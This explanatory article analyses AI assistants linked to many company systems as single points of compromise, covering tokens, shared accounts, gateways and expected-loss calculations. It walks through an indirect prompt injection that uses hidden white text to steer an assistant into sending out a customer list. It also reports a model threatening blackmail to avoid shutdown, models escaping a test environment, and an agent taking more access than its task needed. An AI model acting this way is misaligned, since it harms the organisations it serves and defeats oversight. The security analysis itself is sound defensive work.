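# AI systems with access across an organization as single points of compromise

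## What an integration hub is and how it gets its access

An integration hub is an AI system that can read, and often change, data in many of an organization's separate systems. Users usually see a chat assistant. An employee types a question, and the assistant searches the company's mail, files and customer records and returns a single answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise can all work this way. The underlying systems stay in place, each with its own logins and its own rules about who may see what.

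That reach worries security specialists. An attacker who takes over a mail server gets the mail, but one who takes over a hub may get everything the hub connects to. A component that gives an attacker this kind of reach is a *single point of compromise*. A component's *blast radius* is everything an attacker can read or change after taking it over. People who agree that a hub's blast radius is large still disagree about the remedy. Some would keep broad access out of any one place, some think one well-guarded hub is safer than access scattered over dozens of tools, and others would split the access among separate agents. Much of that dispute depends on how a hub gets its access.

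### Why organizations build hubs

The information an employee needs for one task is often spread across several systems. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* gives the example of ChatGPT preparing a briefing for a client call from recent chat messages, emails with the client, notes from the last call and any support tickets since. Without a hub, somebody has to search four programs and combine the results. OpenAI also reports that companies are tired of separate AI tools that do not work together and want "a unified operating layer". OpenAI sells such a layer, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the buying figures also suggest that companies want one.

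Microsoft (2026) told investors on July 29 that customers had paid for more than 30 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which draws on its users' mail, chats and documents. On the same call, it said NHS England was rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Thirty million is only about 7 percent of Microsoft's roughly 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft gave no newer seat count in October but said daily users had grown nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

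Companies have connected AI to their data faster than their employees have taken up using those connections. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that only about one in four enterprises had not turned on connectors to their own data. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (August 2026), 9 percent of active users at typical firms used plugins, which are add-ons that can link the AI to company data, in a given week, compared with 21 percent at the heaviest-using firms. This gap matters for security because a connection that an administrator sets up under a company-wide account has the same access even when nobody is using it.

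### An example company, and one question's path through its hub

A hypothetical company has six systems: mail, chat, files, customer records, code and personnel. Its one assistant is linked to each system and can read all six. A sales representative may open their own mail, the sales team's chat, most shared files and the customer records, but not the code or personnel records. The representative asks the assistant what has happened with a certain customer since the last call.

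Before it can answer, the assistant needs a *connector* to each system, the link through which a hub reaches one other system. When the representative first uses the file connector, the assistant sends them to the file system's own sign-in page, where they log in and agree to let the assistant read files for them. The file system then issues an *access token*, a digital key that lets one program use another on someone's behalf without a password. *OAuth* is the common standard for issuing these tokens. Microsoft describes this sequence for outside AI tools that read SharePoint, its file-sharing service, and says the token represents both the user and the application.

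Each token has a *scope*, the list of actions it allows, such as reading files but not deleting them. A token issued for the representative can take those actions only on files that the representative may open. Scopes are often broad ("read every file this user can open"), which leaves the user's permissions as the main limit. A token usually works for anyone who holds a copy of it, until it expires or somebody cancels it.

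Once it has tokens, the hub can look for material on the customer in two ways. In a live lookup, it sends a search to each system when the question is asked, and each system checks the representative's permissions before returning anything. With a copied index, the hub copies the systems' contents into its own searchable store in advance, along with a record of who may see what, and searches that store. Microsoft calls its live connectors "federated" and its copying ones "synced". Microsoft and its partners offer more than 100 ready-made connectors, including ones for Salesforce, ServiceNow and Confluence.

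The copied index weakens a hub's permission controls in two ways. First, its record of permissions can be out of date. If the company removes the representative from a project on Monday and the index last refreshed its permissions on Sunday, the assistant will keep answering from that project's files. Some refreshes do not fix this. In Microsoft's connector for its Dynamics 365 business software, a partial refresh picks up changed items but not changed permissions or deletions, which require a full refresh. Second, the account that does the copying needs broad access. Microsoft explains that live connectors query the source for the signed-in user and need no administrator access to it, whereas copying connectors do. A hub with a copied index therefore has powerful access when it copies, and applies each employee's permissions afterwards by filtering a store that already holds everything it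 copied.

Vendors seem to be moving toward live lookup. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) say that the company retired the copied indexes that administrators managed on October 16. They direct customers to live connections for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. Microsoft also urges outside AI vendors to prefer live retrieval, although it still offers connectors that copy data for its own Copilot.

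On May 18, 2026, Microsoft tested the permission checks in four products by asking each to summarize the same SharePoint file under different conditions. When the user had no access to the file, none of the products could open it, so all four passed the basic per-user check on which the rest of the design depends. On a site with an extra restriction that shut the user out, Claude Enterprise reported finding the file and gave a high-level summary drawn from search metadata, the descriptive details that a search returns alongside a file. Copilot's three rivals also ignored a data-protection policy that stopped Copilot. That result is weaker evidence, because administrators had set the policy to block Copilot and Microsoft was grading its competitors.

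After the hub retrieves the passages, it puts them and the representative's question into the model's *context*, the text a language model works from when it replies. Microsoft documents the same order for Copilot, which gathers relevant material and adds it to the prompt before sending it to the model. The reply may be an answer or an action, such as sending a message or updating a customer record. Actions are now a large part of what vendors offer. Microsoft said in July that its Dynamics 365 business software exposes over 650,000 of them to AI agents, under the same permissions and audit trails that apply to human users.

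### Whose permissions the hub uses

So far the assistant has acted with the representative's own permissions. Copilot works this way, and so does ChatGPT's Company Knowledge feature, which, according to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, lets members retrieve only what they are already allowed to see. If the representative asks about a colleague's salary, the personnel system blocks the request, just as it would if the representative had made it directly.

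Now suppose the company had instead given the assistant one account that can read all six systems and is used for everyone's requests. When the representative asks about the salary, the assistant requests the record from the personnel system, which returns it because the account has full rights. The assistant then passes it on, without anyone having broken into a system. The personnel system's log would show only the assistant's account, so an investigator could not tell from it who had asked. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes this pattern in an assistant that serves developers across an organization under the organization's own credentials. A user with no access to a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents.

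A company might choose a shared account because scheduled tasks, such as a report that runs every Monday at six, have no employee signed in. OpenAI introduced connections for whole teams on September 29, 2026, citing the convenience of teammates not each having to connect the same account. The connected account's permissions determine what a task can reach. The same applies to the version of ChatGPT that answers in Slack and Microsoft Teams channels, where everyone in the conversation can see the reply, including people who could not have opened the source. OpenAI leaves it to administrators to limit what these accounts can access.

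Shared accounts appear to be common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43 percent said their organizations used shared service accounts for AI agents, and 74 percent said agents often receive more access than they need. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The respondents were describing agents of every sort, so the survey doesn't show how many hubs rely on shared accounts.

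Goel proposes replacing the broad credentials with tokens that carry each user's own rights. The drawbacks are that someone must build and run the system that manages the tokens, narrow scopes can make tasks fail partway through, and an agent that depends on a particular user's rights can do less on its own.

### How a hub falls into the wrong hands

An attacker can steal the hub's tokens or break into the servers that hold them. The attacker can then present the tokens directly to the mail or customer system, without involving the language model, and the system responds as it would to the hub. Attackers have already done this to AI integrations. The risk is greater when tokens are old, and a third of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey did not know how often their organizations replaced agents' credentials. The servers often also hold employees' past conversations, which may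 include passwords. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, 16 percent of employees said they had entered login credentials or passwords into an AI tool.

An attacker can also steer the model without attacking the servers. *Indirect prompt injection* means hiding instructions in an email, document or web page that an AI system reads and then follows. It works because the model receives the employee's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text. A survey that Gates reported attributes the weakness to language models' inability to tell instructions from data. At the example company, the attacker might email the sales representative a message with a line in white type telling the assistant to collect the customer list and send it to an outside address. The representative doesn't notice the line, but the assistant reads it the next time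 a question involves that customer.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a *confused deputy*: it has legitimate access, and someone without that access tricks it into acting for them. The attacker cannot open the customer records directly, but the assistant can, because the representative can. Giving the hub each user's own permissions stops the representative from reading salaries, but it does not prevent this attack, because the request for the customer list carries the representative's own token and passes every check.

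The remaining route starts inside the organization. An employee with a grudge can use the hub to find in a minute what would have taken weeks to find by opening files. Or the model itself may misuse its access with no attacker involved. Goel tested this with an agent built on GPT-5.1, a model now about a year old. In four of ten runs, the agent chose a tool that could run any command on the computer, though the task required only reading and writing files. Ten runs is a small sample, and using a stronger tool than necessary is far from sabotage, but the result suggests that an agent will sometimes use spare access simply because it is there.

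The blast radius depends on both the route and the account. For the example company, assuming that the scopes allow reading everything and that the hub keeps no copied index:

| What goes wrong | Hub acts with each employee's permissions | Hub uses one shared account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief gets one token | One employee's access to one system | Everything in one system |
| An intruder gets the whole token store | The combined access of every employee who has connected | All six systems |
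| Planted text steers the model | The access of the employee whose question brought the text in | All six systems |
| An employee misuses the hub | What that employee could already open, found faster | All six systems, for anyone who can ask |

When a hub uses each user's own permissions, each credential it stores gives access only to what that user can reach. This limit helps least when someone steals all the credentials. If the personnel manager and the lead engineer have both connected their accounts, the thief can reach both the personnel records and the code.

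### Least privilege, and ways to divide a hub

The standard rule for limiting the damage from a compromise is *least privilege*, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. Goel applies the rule to a simple model of an agent with four parts: a language model, a set of tools, the environment where the tools run, and the agent's authority. Risk arises when the agent can use its tools to exercise more authority than the task needs, especially when text from outsiders can influence what it does.

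The rule of least privilege is hard to apply to a hub. An administrator can list what a payroll program needs because the program has one task. A hub exists to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet, and being able to answer any possible question requires access to everything. The rule therefore has to apply to each request or to a part of the hub's work, not to the hub as a whole.

One way is to divide the data into *compartments*, sets of data and tools that only one agent can use. The example company could give one agent the mail and chat, another the files and customer records, a third the code, and a fourth the personnel records. An *orchestrator*, the component that assigns tasks to several agents and combines their results, would send the representative's question to only the first two agents. The planted email would then reach an agent without access to the customer list,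 as long as the orchestrator did not pass the email's instruction to the second agent.

A *gateway* is a checkpoint through which all of an agent's requests to other systems must pass. It controls the hub's traffic without splitting up the hub. At the example company, it could let the assistant read one customer's record for the representative but block it from sending the whole list to an outside address, whatever text had prompted the attempt. The company would have to write those rules in advance, and the gateway would itself become a component worth attacking.

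## The case that broad access makes a hub the most valuable target

Suppose a thief wants to know what the example company will charge its largest customer next year. The proposed price is in a draft contract among the files, the reasoning behind it is in an email thread, and the lowest figure the sales director would accept is in a chat message. Without a hub, the thief has to get into three systems, learn how each is organized and search it without setting off an alarm. If a hub has access to all three, the thief only has to get into the hub and type a question in plain English.

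People who see broad access as the danger argue that it makes a system a more valuable target. Etay Maor, chief security strategist at the network-security company Cato Networks, told Verdict that an agent with access to personal information is a "treasure trove" and just what a criminal would go after. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a relay that many companies put between their programs and the AI models they use. SQLServerCentral's editorial on the attack, *This Week's AI Trust Problem Became Everyone's Problem*, told companies that route all their keys through one such layer: "You've done the attacker's aggregation work for them."

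Combining records from several systems can also reveal new information. Kumar warns, in *Privacy programs can't see AI connectors*, that an assistant's output from several sources may contain sensitive information that no single system held. At the example company, the mail might show the finance director meeting an unnamed visitor every Thursday. The personnel system might show bonuses for staff who stay until June, and the customer records might show one client asking whether its contract survives a change of owner. A person who sees all three can guess that the company is for sale.

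Both parts of the argument apply fully to a hub that uses one shared account or keeps its own copy of everything, but they are somewhat weaker for a hub that works only with each employee's own permissions.

### Where the argument comes from

The concern predates AI. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. They include least privilege, with the military's need-to-know rule as an example, and *least common mechanism*, which advises minimizing the machinery that all users share and depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that any shared mechanism may carry information from one user to another, and that it must satisfy every user's security needs, which is harder than satisfying one or two people's. A hub is close to the extreme case of a shared mechanism. They also compared uniformly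 protected data to diamonds in a single vault, where anyone who has the combination can take any of them. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that departs from one needs careful review but may be acceptable.

A collection of information can be more secret than any item in it. People who handle state secrets call this the *aggregation problem*. The textbook example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory. One employee's name and number may be harmless, but the whole book shows how many people work there and in which departments. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items when together they reveal a connection that no single item does.

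Labeling documents does not get rid of the problem. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system called ADEPT, which gave each new file the highest classification found among the data that went into it. A hub could likewise give each answer the classification of its most sensitive source. In the example of the company for sale, however, each source is fairly routine, but the answer may be the most sensitive fact in the company.

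The 2003 debate about software monoculture added the idea that many systems can fail together. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because a flaw in software that nearly everyone runs lets one attack spread to nearly everyone. In an interview quoted in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Geer said that a world running only Linux would be just as badly off. A monoculture puts the same flaw in many separate systems, whereas a hub puts everything an organization has behind one system. The two dangers compound when thousands of companies buy their hubs from a handful of vendors, since a flaw in one product then exposes everything behind the hubs of thousands of companies.

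The analyst Michael Gartenberg, a critic of the 2003 report, made the reasonable argument that any popular system draws attackers. He recalled that Macintosh users had regular trouble with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was larger. By that logic, replacing one popular hub with three would only give attackers three systems to study. But the concern is also about how much an attacker gains from one success, which his argument does not address. Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, later described a choice between accepting uniformity because it makes risk easier to manage consistently and avoiding it to survive.

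### How minor weaknesses join into a route

A company's records contain valuable data as well as information that would help an attacker steal it. At the example company, according to a support ticket, the team has postponed an update to the customer database until January because the update breaks invoicing. According to a security tester's report from the spring, any laptop in the office can open that database's administration page. A spreadsheet lists the machines that still lack updates. In a chat from two years ago, one administrator gave another the password to the page, and nobody has changed it since.

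Suppose records in four different systems show which machine is weak, why it will stay weak until January, where to reach it from and how to log in. Each record is an ordinary lapse, and most companies have hundreds like it. Together they give an intruder a way in. A person who had access to all four systems and knew what to look for could piece this together in a week of reading. A model that can search every system can do it in answer to one question, and it can connect records that share no words, such as a ticket that refers to a machine by number and a chat that refers to it by nickname. That ability is much of what companies pay for, and their own security staff can use it to find the same route and close it.

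Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on criminals and spies who used its Claude models, describes a data thief that appeared to be collecting bug-bounty submissions as reconnaissance on particular targets. Bug bounties are payments that companies offer outsiders for reporting flaws. The thief claimed to have earned legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it broke into and extorted.

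Intruders have also broken into large collections of known security flaws. Menn (2017), in *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013*, reported for Reuters that a skilled group had reached the database in which Microsoft tracked flaws in its own products, including critical ones it had not yet fixed. Five former employees described the breach in separate interviews, but Microsoft declined to discuss it. The group had used a flaw in Java to get into employees' Macintosh computers at several technology companies, then moved into the corporate networks. Little more than a password protected Microsoft's database. The company later cut the database off from the corporate network and required a second proof of identity.

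It is uncertain whether the thieves used what they took. Microsoft compared the dates of later break-ins at other organizations with the dates the flaws entered its database, and concluded that attackers had used some of the flaws but could have learned of them in other ways. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to settle the question. It relied on automatic crash reports, and a sophisticated attack usually doesn't crash anything. The evidence from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is firmer. Mozilla disclosed in 2015 that an intruder had got into a database with ten severe, unfixed flaws, and that somebody had used one of them against Firefox users.

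Anthropic now holds a much larger store through Project Glasswing, which uses AI models to look for flaws in widely used software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the number of flaws reported to the software's maintainers as 4,866. This number comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. Removing 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn entries, 193 not yet reported and 217 marked as fixed leaves 4,866 entries that Anthropic has reported and not marked as fixed.

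The number of usable holes is smaller. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the 217 fixes include only findings marked as fixed in the ledger, while Anthropic (2026) counts 629 reported findings for which maintainers have released a fix. Subtracting those 629 from Anthropic's total of 5,087 reports leaves about 4,460. Some of these are not flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

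A thief would also get nothing from the public ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry shows only a coded fingerprint of the finding, and later its status and severity. The affected project's name stays hidden until the period for private repair has ended. Details of the findings are in Anthropic's own files and in the inboxes and ticket systems of 680 projects. If a company maintains one of those projects and connects its ticket system to a hub, the hub can read that project's reports too.

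Lists of flaws in public code are probably losing value to attackers, who can increasingly make their own. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent this year. Known flaws also often go unused. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck sells data on exploited flaws, and its count covers only flaws that are now public, which people have had a chance to repair. A company's private records are less likely to lose value this way, because no model can work out from public code that the example company has put off an update until January, or what its administrators'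 password is.

### The expected loss, with numbers

A small calculation shows what the concentration argument needs in order to hold. Let each of the example company's six systems be worth 1, and let each have a 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year. The expected yearly loss is the chance multiplied by the worth, added up over the systems:

6 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.30

Now the company adds a hub. Someone who takes over the hub gets all six systems' contents, worth 6, plus whatever the combination reveals, which we can put at 2. The company guards the hub better than its other systems, so its chance of a breach is only 2 percent:

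8 × 0.02 = 0.16

The hub is less than half as likely to be compromised as any one of the six systems. Adding it still raises the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.46, because the six systems keep their own logins and weaknesses and the hub gives attackers another way in.

It pays for itself in security only if it also makes the six systems safer, for instance by letting the company close accounts that people no longer need. If *p* is each system's new chance of a breach, the hub breaks even when 6*p* + 0.16 = 0.30, so *p* has to fall below about 2.3 percent. The company would have to more than halve the risk to every system it owns. The result depends heavily on how well it guards the hub:

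| Yearly chance of a hub breach | Expected loss the hub adds | Each system's chance must fall from 5% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 3.7% |
| 2% | 0.16 | 2.3% |
| 3% | 0.24 | 1.0% |
| 3.75% | 0.30 | Break-even is impossible |

The extra 2 for combined records matters less than the attention it gets suggests. Without it, the hub would add 0.12 instead of 0.16, and the break-even chance for each system would be 3 percent. Permissions matter more. If the hub works with each employee's own rights, so that a typical breach exposes 2 instead of 8, it adds only 0.04, and the break-even chance is about 4.3 percent.

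All these figures are invented, and the calculation is simplified. It ignores the hub's usefulness, though a company may sensibly accept some extra risk for the work a hub saves. It treats reading data and changing data as equally harmful. It also counts a record twice if thieves take it from both the hub and its home system in the same year, but correcting this only lowers the result from 0.46 to 0.454.

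The average loss from the six systems is 0.30 whether they fail separately or together, because averages add up either way, but the chance of losing all six in one year depends on whether the breaches are independent. If they are, that chance is 0.05 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 64 million. With the hub, it is 1 in 50. This comparison is the strongest arithmetic support for the concentration argument, but it overstates the hub's effect because real systems are seldom independent. Many companies use one sign-in service for everything, and an intruder who controls that service can already open all six systems. If that happens in one year out of a hundred, the hub raises the chance of total loss from 1 percent to about 3 percent, which is serious but a far smaller increase than the independent case suggests.

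However, links to the six systems may expose even a well-guarded hub. An intruder in the mail system can plant instructions for the hub to read, and one in the chat system may find a password to the hub. In about 26 percent of years, somebody breaches at least one of the six systems. If the intruder also got into the hub in one in ten of those years, the hub's chance of a breach would rise from 2 percent to about 4.6 percent, and its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.37.

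### Whether attackers still need to choose

The calculation so far treats the chance of a breach as fixed, like the chance of a flood, but attackers choose their targets. The concentration argument depends on them going where the most data is. Critics can object that this reflects a time when attacks took more effort. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, observes that sophisticated hackers used to pick high-value targets for that reason, and that AI agents remove much of the effort. If nearly everything is worth attacking, a company gains little by keeping its data in small, scattered places.

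Saltzer and Schroeder used the term *work factor* for the effort needed to defeat a protection, which a designer should compare with the attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password. Trying all 456,976 possibilities would be daunting for someone typing at a terminal, but would take less than half a second on a machine that tries a million per second.

The example company's numbers show what a change like this does. Read the 5 and 2 percent as the chance that a single attack succeeds, and suppose that stolen data is worth as much to the thief as its loss costs the company. One attack on a single system then brings in 0.05 on average, and one attack on the hub brings in 0.16. Whether an attack pays depends on its cost:

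| Cost of one attack | Average profit from the hub | Average profit from one system | What is worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.15 | Nothing |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.05 | Only the hub |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Everything |

In the middle row, the concentration argument is right because building the hub gives attackers a reason to attack that they did not have before. In the bottom row, the hub is still the best single target, but attackers would come without it, and the six small systems together are worth more to them (0.24) than the hub is. Cheap attacks therefore make small targets unsafe without making the hub less attractive. An attacker with limited time would still start with the hub, as long as attacking it cost less than 3.2 times as much as attacking one small system.

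The objection helps the hub's defenders only if AI increases the chance of a breach faster for neglected systems than for hubs. Say that cheap attacks double each small system's yearly chance of a breach to 10 percent, while the hub, which is better guarded, stays at 2 percent. The company's expected loss without a hub is now 0.60. The hub breaks even if it lowers each system's chance to about 7.3 percent, a cut of roughly a quarter, where before it needed a cut of more than half. If the hub's own chance also doubles, to 4 percent, the required cut is again more than half.

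Anthropic's September report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, has evidence on both sides of that question. Several of the operations were as indiscriminate as the objection predicts. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys that developers had left in them. A Russian-speaking group found a method that worked against one AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic concluded that obscurity no longer protects anyone and that everything connected to the internet is a potential target. In a separate study of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

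The largest thefts came from places where many organizations' data or keys were stored together. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens for Microsoft's cloud services, covering more than 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, an attacker who got into a software vendor took data from thousands of its customers. The report describes no attack of this scale on a company's internal AI assistant. A software provider is not strictly a hub, but it resembles one because it held working access to many other organizations' systems in one place. The intruders who used SolarWinds Orion in 2020 and the chat assistant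 Salesloft Drift in 2025 also sought this kind of access.

These cases suggest that attackers search widely because searching takes little effort, then take full advantage of any concentrated target they find. The sample is skewed, though, because Anthropic can see only attackers who use its models, and it chose the cases it thought most notable. That favors large thefts over the many small ones that nobody writes up.

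The report also weakens one part of the concentration argument, that a hub is valuable because it spares the attacker the work of collecting data. In one intrusion, a single stolen developer token led to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If agents can map an unfamiliar company in an afternoon, a hub saves an attacker hours rather than weeks. The hub remains a single place to attack, but having the data already sorted is worth less than it was.

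A hub has one attraction that ordinary databases lack, the AI itself. Attackers can resell keys to AI services or use them to run their own agents at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. For about three weeks, the ShinyHunters affiliates ran agents on a key stolen from one victim to attack other organizations.

### When the model misuses its own access

A hub can do harm without any attacker. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers as agents with access to email at a fictional company. In one experiment, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, although nobody had suggested it. To make the threat, the model had to connect two unrelated facts from the emails,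 much as an outside attacker would. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Those models are long out of date. On July 30, 2026, a post listed on Anthropic's *Security* news page disclosed three more recent, accidental cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. The tests measured hacking ability, so the models were supposed to break into systems, but only inside the test environment. Their behavior is closer to that of Goel's agent, which picked a more powerful tool than it needed, than to blackmail. A company would still have to add the chance of such behavior to the hub's 2 percent. Better security on the other six systems would not reduce that chance, because the model would be using access that the company had given it.

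## The case that one guarded hub is safer than scattered access

Supporters of consolidation think the expected-loss calculation was wrong to compare a hub with six systems that have only their own logins. By the time a company debates buying a hub, its employees have often connected their own AI tools. The realistic choice is then between one hub the company runs and dozens of connections it doesn't know about.

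Suppose three people in marketing at the example company have linked a meeting-notes app to their mail, an engineer has given a coding agent access to the code, and somebody in finance pastes spreadsheets into a personal chatbot account. Then the maker of the notes app announces a break-in. The security team has to find out who connected the app, to which systems and with what permissions. The mail and chat administrators can each list the tokens their own system issued, but nobody has a complete list, and the personal chatbot account appears on neither. If the company had offered note-taking through an official hub, one administrator could have cut off the app in a single step. Attackers have already used this kind of connection, getting into the hosting company Vercel through a tool that an employee had connected.

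Microsoft argues that its Copilot connectors are safer than scattered access because they let a company control access in one place. Administrators approve each connection, give it narrow permissions and can withdraw it quickly when the risk changes. They can also see who opened what in Microsoft's audit records, without relying on each outside vendor's logs.

### How much access employees hand out on their own

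Security specialists call the use of unapproved AI tools at work *shadow AI*. The best-known figures on it come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which this year covered 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the study, reports that the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20 to 43 percent in a year. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Only 29 percent of the organizations regularly audited for unapproved AI.

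The study is weak evidence. Its sample is not statistical and covers different organizations each year, so some of the jump from 20 to 43 percent may come from who took part. IBM also sells the identity and security products that the findings favor. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* supports the same conclusion, citing Netskope's finding that almost a third of workers use AI covertly, but Netskope is also a security vendor.

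In IBM's figures, complex security systems were associated with breaches that cost about $208,000 more than average, and poor visibility into which applications a company has with breaches that cost about $201,000 more. A hub might ease both problems. But the largest increase, about $227,000, was associated with breaches that came through a supplier, and a company that buys a hub takes on a supplier with access to nearly everything. These associations don't show that a hub would have prevented a breach.

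### The reference monitor

The idea of sending all access through one guarded point is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The main threat was a legitimate user who turned hostile and wrote programs to get around the machine's controls. Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

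- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it every time, with no way around it.
- It is small enough that people can test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The study warned that gathering data and applications in one place made a computer "a uniquely attractive target". The Air Force wanted shared machines anyway, because its commands needed to exchange information quickly and separate computers were expensive. The study's panel guessed that secure sharing might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running computers that handled classified data. The study thus accepted concentration if it came with a proper checkpoint, which is the strongest form of the argument for consolidation.

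Anderson found that existing systems fell well short. The operating system GCOS III, for example, confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever it did work on the program's behalf. With 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was also too large to test completely. A hub with one shared account has much the same flaw as GCOS III, since it does work for each user with rights the user lacks.

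The language model in a hub meets none of the three requirements for a reference monitor. Employees can bypass it by opening files directly or with another tool, it is far too large to test completely, and outsiders can tamper with it through the text it reads. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which studies AI agents as if they were operating systems, concludes that a security rule in a model's instructions cannot work as a reference monitor, because the rule arrives in the same input as the untrusted data it should control.

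A gateway outside the model does better. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes one that sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool and the tool's settings for each request to a separate program that applies the company's rules. The settings matter because a tool that adds copies of a running service can also reduce them to zero, which shuts the service down. The gateway also records a fingerprint of each tool's description when the company approves it, which exposes any later change. It logs every decision and limits how many requests an agent can make. Planted text cannot rewrite rules that sit outside the model, and a fixed set of rules may be short enough to test.

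The hardest requirement for a gateway is that agents must not be able to bypass it. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a gateway into an operating system, originally claimed to cover all 123 paths by which an agent could reach the system. The paper withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43. The author miscounted despite controlling the whole design. A company with six purchased systems has less control, and its staff can install new tools at any time. Microsoft's May tests found an uncovered path in Excel, where ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarized an open file even though its settings forbade extracting the contents, while Copilot refused. Microsoft was again testing its competitors' products, but the result illustrates why limits set in the official hub do not bind tools outside it.

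Even a perfect reference monitor checks only whether a user is allowed to take an action, not whether the user wanted it, so it would approve the planted email's request for the customer list. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a checkpoint that must allow or refuse on the spot will therefore either block legitimate work or let attacks through. It proposes holding an agent's action in a staging area and checking it before it takes effect, which gives the checkpoint more information. The agent also has to be told when the checkpoint refuses an action, or it will carry on as if the action had happened.

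Anderson's study judged that a secure query system was feasible even on the machines of 1972, as long as the check covered every reference to the database and users could do nothing except ask questions. It found no available system safe when users could write their own programs. A hub that only looks things up resembles the query system, but one that runs code and takes actions is closer to a system that users can program. Since text from outsiders can steer such a hub, the people in effect programming it may not be employees.

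### Answers limited to what the asker may open

The main safeguard in today's hubs is the *permission-trimmed answer*, which draws only on material that the person asking could already open. Slack, the workplace chat service, says that when somebody asks its AI for a summary, the software fetches messages using that person's access list and the same code that runs Slack's ordinary search. Only the person who asked sees the result. If a data-protection rule later removes a message, Slack also invalidates the summaries made from it. According to Slack's current help page, the check reflects the member's access at the time of the request. Microsoft describes the same rule for Copilot.

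Checking permissions before text reaches the model is a stronger protection than instructing the model to keep secrets, because a model can't reveal a passage it never received, even if a planted email contains instructions to do so. With live lookup, the company relies only on the permission systems it already had, but with a copied index it must also trust the hub's filter.

A trimmed answer is only as good as the permissions behind it, and in most companies those permissions are a mess. Suppose someone in the personnel department saved a salary spreadsheet in 2021 to a folder the whole company can open, and for five years nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. An employee who asks the new assistant what managers earn gets the answer in seconds, even though the hub has followed every rule. Microsoft's own IT department warns that with Copilot "the old method of security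 through obscurity doesn't cut it". Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that the fault lies in years of accumulated permissions, which Copilot only reflects.

That defense is fair but incomplete. The spreadsheet was always open to everyone, but in practice it was protected because nobody could find it, and the hub removes that protection. Microsoft tells administrators to find overshared sites, make sure that each site has an owner and clean up unused ones. A company that does this before switching on the hub ends up safer than it was, and might never have done it otherwise, but one that switches the hub on first ends up less safe. Microsoft also offers a setting that hides a sensitive site from Copilot's searches, but it is a weak substitute for this cleanup. In the May tests, users could still find a file on a hidden site in all four products, including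 Copilot, if they had recently worked with it.

### When a hub ignored its limits

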